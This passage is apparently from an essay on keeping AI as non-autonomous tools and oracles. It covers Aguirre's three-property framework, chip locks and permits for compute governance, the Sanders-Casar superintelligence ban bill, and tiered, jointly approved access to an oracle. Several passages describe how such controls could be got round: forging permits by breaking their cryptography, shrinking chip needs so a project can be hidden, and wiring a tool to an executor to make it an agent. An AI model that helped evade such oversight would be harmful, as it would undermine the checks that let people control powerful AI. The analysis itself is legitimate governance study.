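If tools tend to lose to agents in the market, governments could change its rules. The physicist Anthony Aguirre proposed this in an online book, *Keep the Future Human*. One chapter, *Engineering the future*, sorts AI by three properties: autonomy, generality and capability. An auction-bidding program is autonomous, a small language model is general, and the Go program AlphaGo is highly capable, but each has only one of the properties to a high degree. Systems with two are riskier and need careful management. Aguirre would forbid systems with all three.

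Aguirre would allow some tools, including passive oracles. A formal oracle like the one in Christiano's story would be extremely capable and fairly general but not autonomous, so it would fall into the group that needs careful management. Aguirre admits that doing without more powerful AI would delay cures for diseases, which he considers a real loss. He argues that people can always build such AI later, once they know how to do it safely, but could not undo a catastrophe.

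*How to not build AGI* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes enforcing a ban by controlling the specialised chips that powerful AI needs, because they are expensive, hard to make and easy to count. Makers could build in several kinds of lock. A chip could work only in an approved location, or connect only to chips on an approved list, which would limit the size of any cluster. It could also stop after a set number of operations unless it received a new permit. A chip that performed 10¹⁵ operations a second would use up a permit for 10²¹ operations in about 12 days. If a government found that the chip's owner was breaking the rules, it could withhold the next permit.

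A formal oracle could weaken these controls in at least two ways. The locks depend on cryptography, so someone who used the oracle to break the cipher behind the permits could forge permits. The oracle could also help find better algorithms, which would reduce the number of chips a dangerous project needs. If a project needs 100,000 chips today and the number halves every year, it will need only 98 in ten years, few enough to hide in an ordinary office. *AGI Ruin* argues that refraining from building dangerous AI only buys time unless progress in both hardware and software stops. An oracle that answered questions about how to train AI would shorten that time.

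The rules would also have to be international, as Aguirre recognises, because a company can get around a local ban by moving. In the 2021 chat, Yudkowsky questioned the point of a delay "if we all die at the end". One answer is that people could use the time for the slow work an oracle can't do, such as testing, replacing old software and negotiating.

In 2025, Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote a scenario for Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that studies emerging technologies, in which powerful AI tools with limited agency provide many of the benefits that people expect from more autonomous AI. They also wrote a companion scenario about d/acc, the decentralised and defensive approach that Buterin favours. Buterin and Aguirre were among the experts they consulted. The institute presents the scenarios as plausible under certain conditions, and it set up forecasting questions about their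 milestones. The scenarios show how a world of tools might work, but they are not evidence that it will overcome the economic pressure that Branwen describes.

In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a much stricter law, which Sanders's office announced on 3 September 2026 in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal agency had written safety rules. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. The bill would also commit the United States to seeking agreements that prevent anyone in the world from building superintelligence. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that several employees of leading AI companies supported the bill but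 that it was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. It had not become law by early December.

The bill doesn't really favour tools over agents, because its main test is ability. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so. A second definition covers AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A theorem prover that knew only mathematics might fall outside both definitions, but a general model used only for formal questions would not, even if it couldn't act on its own. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban.

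A test based on autonomy, like Aguirre's, would leave more room for oracles but would be easier to evade. An owner can turn a tool into an agent by connecting the same model to a program that carries out its answers, so an inspector would have to look at how people use the model as well as at the model itself. Ability is easier to measure, which may be a good enough reason to base a criminal law on it.

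### Who would ask the questions?

Each of these plans gives somebody the power to decide what the oracle may answer. A company that owned it would decide, subject to the law. Under the Sanders and Casar bill, a cabinet-level agency with a scientific advisory board would monitor advanced systems and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as conducting unauthorised cyberattacks. Aguirre worries about concentrated power in either companies or government. He suggests public or nonprofit ownership under strong safety rules, with access tiered by risk.

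Tiered access could suit a formal oracle fairly well. Anyone might be allowed to ask for a proof of a well-known conjecture, while only licensed laboratories could ask about molecules. Questions about ciphers or the design of AI could require approval from several governments. A scoring program can still disguise its purpose, so reviewers would need to reject any program they didn't understand.

Joint approval would also protect against the unilateralist's curse, because no single owner could go ahead alone. If five governments each had their own oracle and a 10% chance of wrongly approving a terrible question, there would be a 41% chance that at least one would go ahead. If they shared one oracle and four of the five had to agree, the chance would be about one in 2,000. A good question that each government had a 90% chance of approving would still get through 92% of the time.

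These figures depend on the governments judging independently, and they might not. All five could want the same weapon or believe the same mistaken adviser. They would also have to agree to share the machine and to prevent anyone from building another. A country ahead in AI would be giving up its lead, and would probably want good evidence that its rivals had no oracle of their own.
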